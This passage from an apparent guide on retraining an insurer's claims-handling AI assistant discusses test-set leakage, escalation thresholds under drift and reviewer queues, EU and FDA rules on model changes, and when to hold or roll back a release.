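A frozen set is informative only while its claims stay out of training. Suppose it includes 400 old escalated claims, the assistant would get 60% of them right, and a colleague builds the next training batch from the full log. If 100 of the 400 are in that batch and the assistant memorises them, its accuracy on the 400 rises from 60% to 70% and its escalations fall from 400 to about 300, which would look the same as a real improvement. After four such releases, each with a different 100, the assistant would answer all 400 correctly, though it might be no better at new claims of the same kinds.

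Claims can also leak when a neighbour's claim from the same storm is nearly identical to one in the test set, or when someone uses a test claim as an example in a prompt or stores it in the assistant's memory. Choosing between versions can also inflate the score. If the insurer tries ten equally good candidates and keeps the one that scores best on the 400 claims, luck alone can raise its score by up to about 4 points.

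The insurer can protect the set in several ways:

- Assign claims to the test set at random on arrival, before they reach the log that feeds training, and keep all claims from one policyholder or event on the same side.
- Search each training batch for text that closely matches a test claim.
- Keep a second, sealed set and use it only once or twice a year. If scores on the working set have risen more than scores on the sealed one, the working set has probably leaked.
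- Replace part of the working set every few months, and run stored older versions on the new claims so that the results remain comparable.

Reviewers also need to recheck the answers when policy terms change, since a claim covered in January may not be covered in June.

The insurer needs to write new exceptions for each release, because real claims similar to the old ones may arrive and be used in training. Some batches may be harder than others, so a fall in the raw escalation rate from 70% in March to 60% in June is weak evidence that the assistant has changed. The insurer should compare the escalation rates of the original assistant, the current one and the candidate on the same batch.

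### When the model drifts and the reviewers are busy

When the assistant becomes less reliable, the insurer needs more reviews, and the extra reviews lengthen the queue. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this conflict in *Operating Imperfect AI*. Each task arrives with a risk score, and a controller decides whether to automate the task or send it to a fixed team of reviewers. The system switches at random between normal periods and periods of *drift*, in which the same score corresponds to a higher expected loss. The controller is always told which kind of period the system is in.

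The best policy is to escalate a task when

expected cost of an error ≥ review fee + cost of lengthening the queue.

The last term is the extra delay that one more task causes for the tasks behind it, now and later. In the paper's simulation, the average penalty for an error is 50s² for a task with risk score s, and the penalty for a review is 2. With no queue penalty, the controller should escalate tasks scoring above 0.20. If the queue adds 6 to the review penalty, the cut-off rises to 0.40. Drift doubles the error penalty, which lowers the cut-off to 0.28 at the same queue penalty.

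Wang and Rachev prove that the controller should escalate less as the backlog grows. They also prove that it should escalate more during drift, but only if drift increases the harm from errors by more than it increases the harm from queueing. That condition can fail when drift lasts a long time, because the controller then has to save reviewers' time for worse cases later.

The simulation compares three policies:

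| Policy | Average cost | Average number in the queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cut-off | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Cut-off responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Cut-off responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Responding to drift as well as the queue cut the severe error rate nearly in half and lowered the cost by about 4%. The comparison with a fixed cut-off is less convincing, because the cut-off tested sent the five reviewers hardly any cases. With a queue of 0.22, they were almost idle. A fixed cut-off of 0.30 would cost about 23 a minute, less than any policy in the table, according to a standard queueing formula with the paper's parameters. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a moving threshold saves, though the theorems don't depend on the simulation.

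The most practical result is that no threshold can both keep selective risk under its cap and stop the backlog from growing if the escalations required exceed review capacity on average. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 2,200 claims a week, and that staying under the cap means escalating 2,000 claims in a normal week and 3,000 in a week of drift. If drift affects one week in ten, the average load is 2,100, and each week of drift leaves a backlog of 800 claims that takes four weeks to clear. If drift affects one week in four, the average load is 2,250, and either the backlog keeps growing or the insurer exceeds its risk cap. The insurer then needs more reviewers, fewer claims or a better assistant.

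In practice, the insurer would not know immediately that drift had begun. The simulated drift lasted five minutes on average, while an audit of the claims assistant may take weeks to reveal a rise in errors. Wang and Rachev also treat drift as coming from outside the system. When a release causes the drift, the insurer can restore the previous version, an option their model leaves out.

### When the remaining cases are harder

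Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right and work at a constant speed, and they suggest studying fatigue next. Successful retraining would make both assumptions less plausible, because it removes the easiest cases from the reviewers' queue.

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 weekly escalations take 6 minutes each, because the reviewer can decide them from the file, and the other 500 take 30 minutes because they need a phone call. Review then takes 24,000 minutes a week, or 12 per claim. If the assistant learns to answer 1,000 of the easier claims, escalations fall by half but review time falls only to 18,000 minutes. The average review now takes 18 minutes, so its cost rises from $10 to about $15 if pay stays the same. An insurer that kept using the $10 figure would overestimate its savings.

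Accuracy may also fall, as it did with lopsided mixes in the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, though they did not test harder cases. The insurer can measure this by sending a few escalated claims each week to a second reviewer, who doesn't see the first answer, and tracking how often the two disagree on each type of claim. If reviewers become less accurate, the training labels will get worse, as will the audit results if the same people do the audits.

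### What the rules require

*Article 15* (European Commission edition) is the most relevant provision of the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must minimise the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops that remain.

It is uncertain whether this covers an assistant that the insurer retrains in batches. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, reads the feedback-loop clause as applying to systems that learn online, meaning they update continuously. It adds that other systems may still have to deal with feedback loops under the general duty to maintain accuracy. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that continue to learn as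 "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not fit a monthly release with human approval very well.

The distinction also matters under *Article 43*, again in the European Commission's edition, which requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A company that retrains in batches may therefore fall outside the feedback-loop clause but also be unable to use this exemption.

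These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, and mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Annex III includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims, so the assistant in the example would probably not count as high-risk.

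The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows a manufacturer to describe in advance the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A hospital supplier could use such a plan to retrain an X-ray system on images that doctors had resolved.

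The December 2024 edition of the FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends several of the safeguards described above. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data separate from the people and processes that train the model. It should test each modified device against both the original version and the most recent one. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not introduce the change.

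Comparing each version with the original matters because small losses add up. If the insurer allowed selective risk to rise by one percentage point with each release, eight releases could take it from 5% to 13% without breaking the rule.

### When to hold a release, go back or raise the threshold

The insurer should write its decision rules before it sees the results, because a release that has taken weeks to prepare is hard to abandon. The following rules use the measures above.

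| Action | When to take it |
|---|---|
| Hold the release | The candidate answers more of the frozen claims that nobody can decide from the file, costs more than the current version on newly written exceptions, or can't be shown to meet the cap on selective risk |
| Restore the earlier version | Errors rise after a release, and the earlier version makes fewer of them on the same audited claims |
| Raise the threshold | The extra errors have scores just above the threshold, and the reviewers have time for more claims |
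| Escalate a whole type of claim | The extra errors are mostly in one type, or scores no longer rank claims within it |

Running the earlier version on the audited claims is important because errors can rise for reasons unrelated to the release. If both versions do equally badly, the traffic has probably changed, and reverting would only lose what the assistant has learned since. The comparison needs no new reviews, since the audits already supply the right answers.

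Raising the threshold is the quickest response. In the earlier example, moving it from 0.80 to 0.85 cost a net $500 a week, which is a small amount for the week or two it may take to find a cause. But a higher threshold wouldn't catch the errors from the misread exclusion clause, because those wrong answers score 0.97.

The insurer also shouldn't wait for 95% certainty before restoring an earlier version. In the first section's example, a more competent version saved $7,500 a week compared with the old one, and a less cautious version cost an extra $10,000. Going back is therefore cheaper once the chance that the new version is the less cautious kind exceeds 7,500 / 17,500, or 43%. If one release in ten is of that kind, an evidence score of about 7 is enough to reach 43%. A score of 20 suits a decision that is hard to reverse, but the insurer can release the new version again if further audits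 clear it.

Some of this can be automated. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, from a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends repeating the full set of tests after every retraining and rolling back automatically if the new model does worse. It also recommends labelling high-confidence cases automatically where possible, which could feed the claims assistant's most confident errors back into training. Its list of cases to flag for review includes low-confidence predictions and user corrections but no random sample of confident answers, so an insurer that followed it would have to add the audits.

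Sometimes it is best not to retrain. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary of research at the payments company, weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an ageing model. The method uses past records to forecast how each option would perform, then compares pessimistic estimates of their total costs. An insurer using it should include the cost of the audits, recalibration and new test cases that each release requires.

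To restore an earlier version of the assistant, the insurer has to bring back the old weights along with the threshold, recalibration map and memory entries that went with them, because the old assistant's scores mean what they did in testing only when all four are used together.
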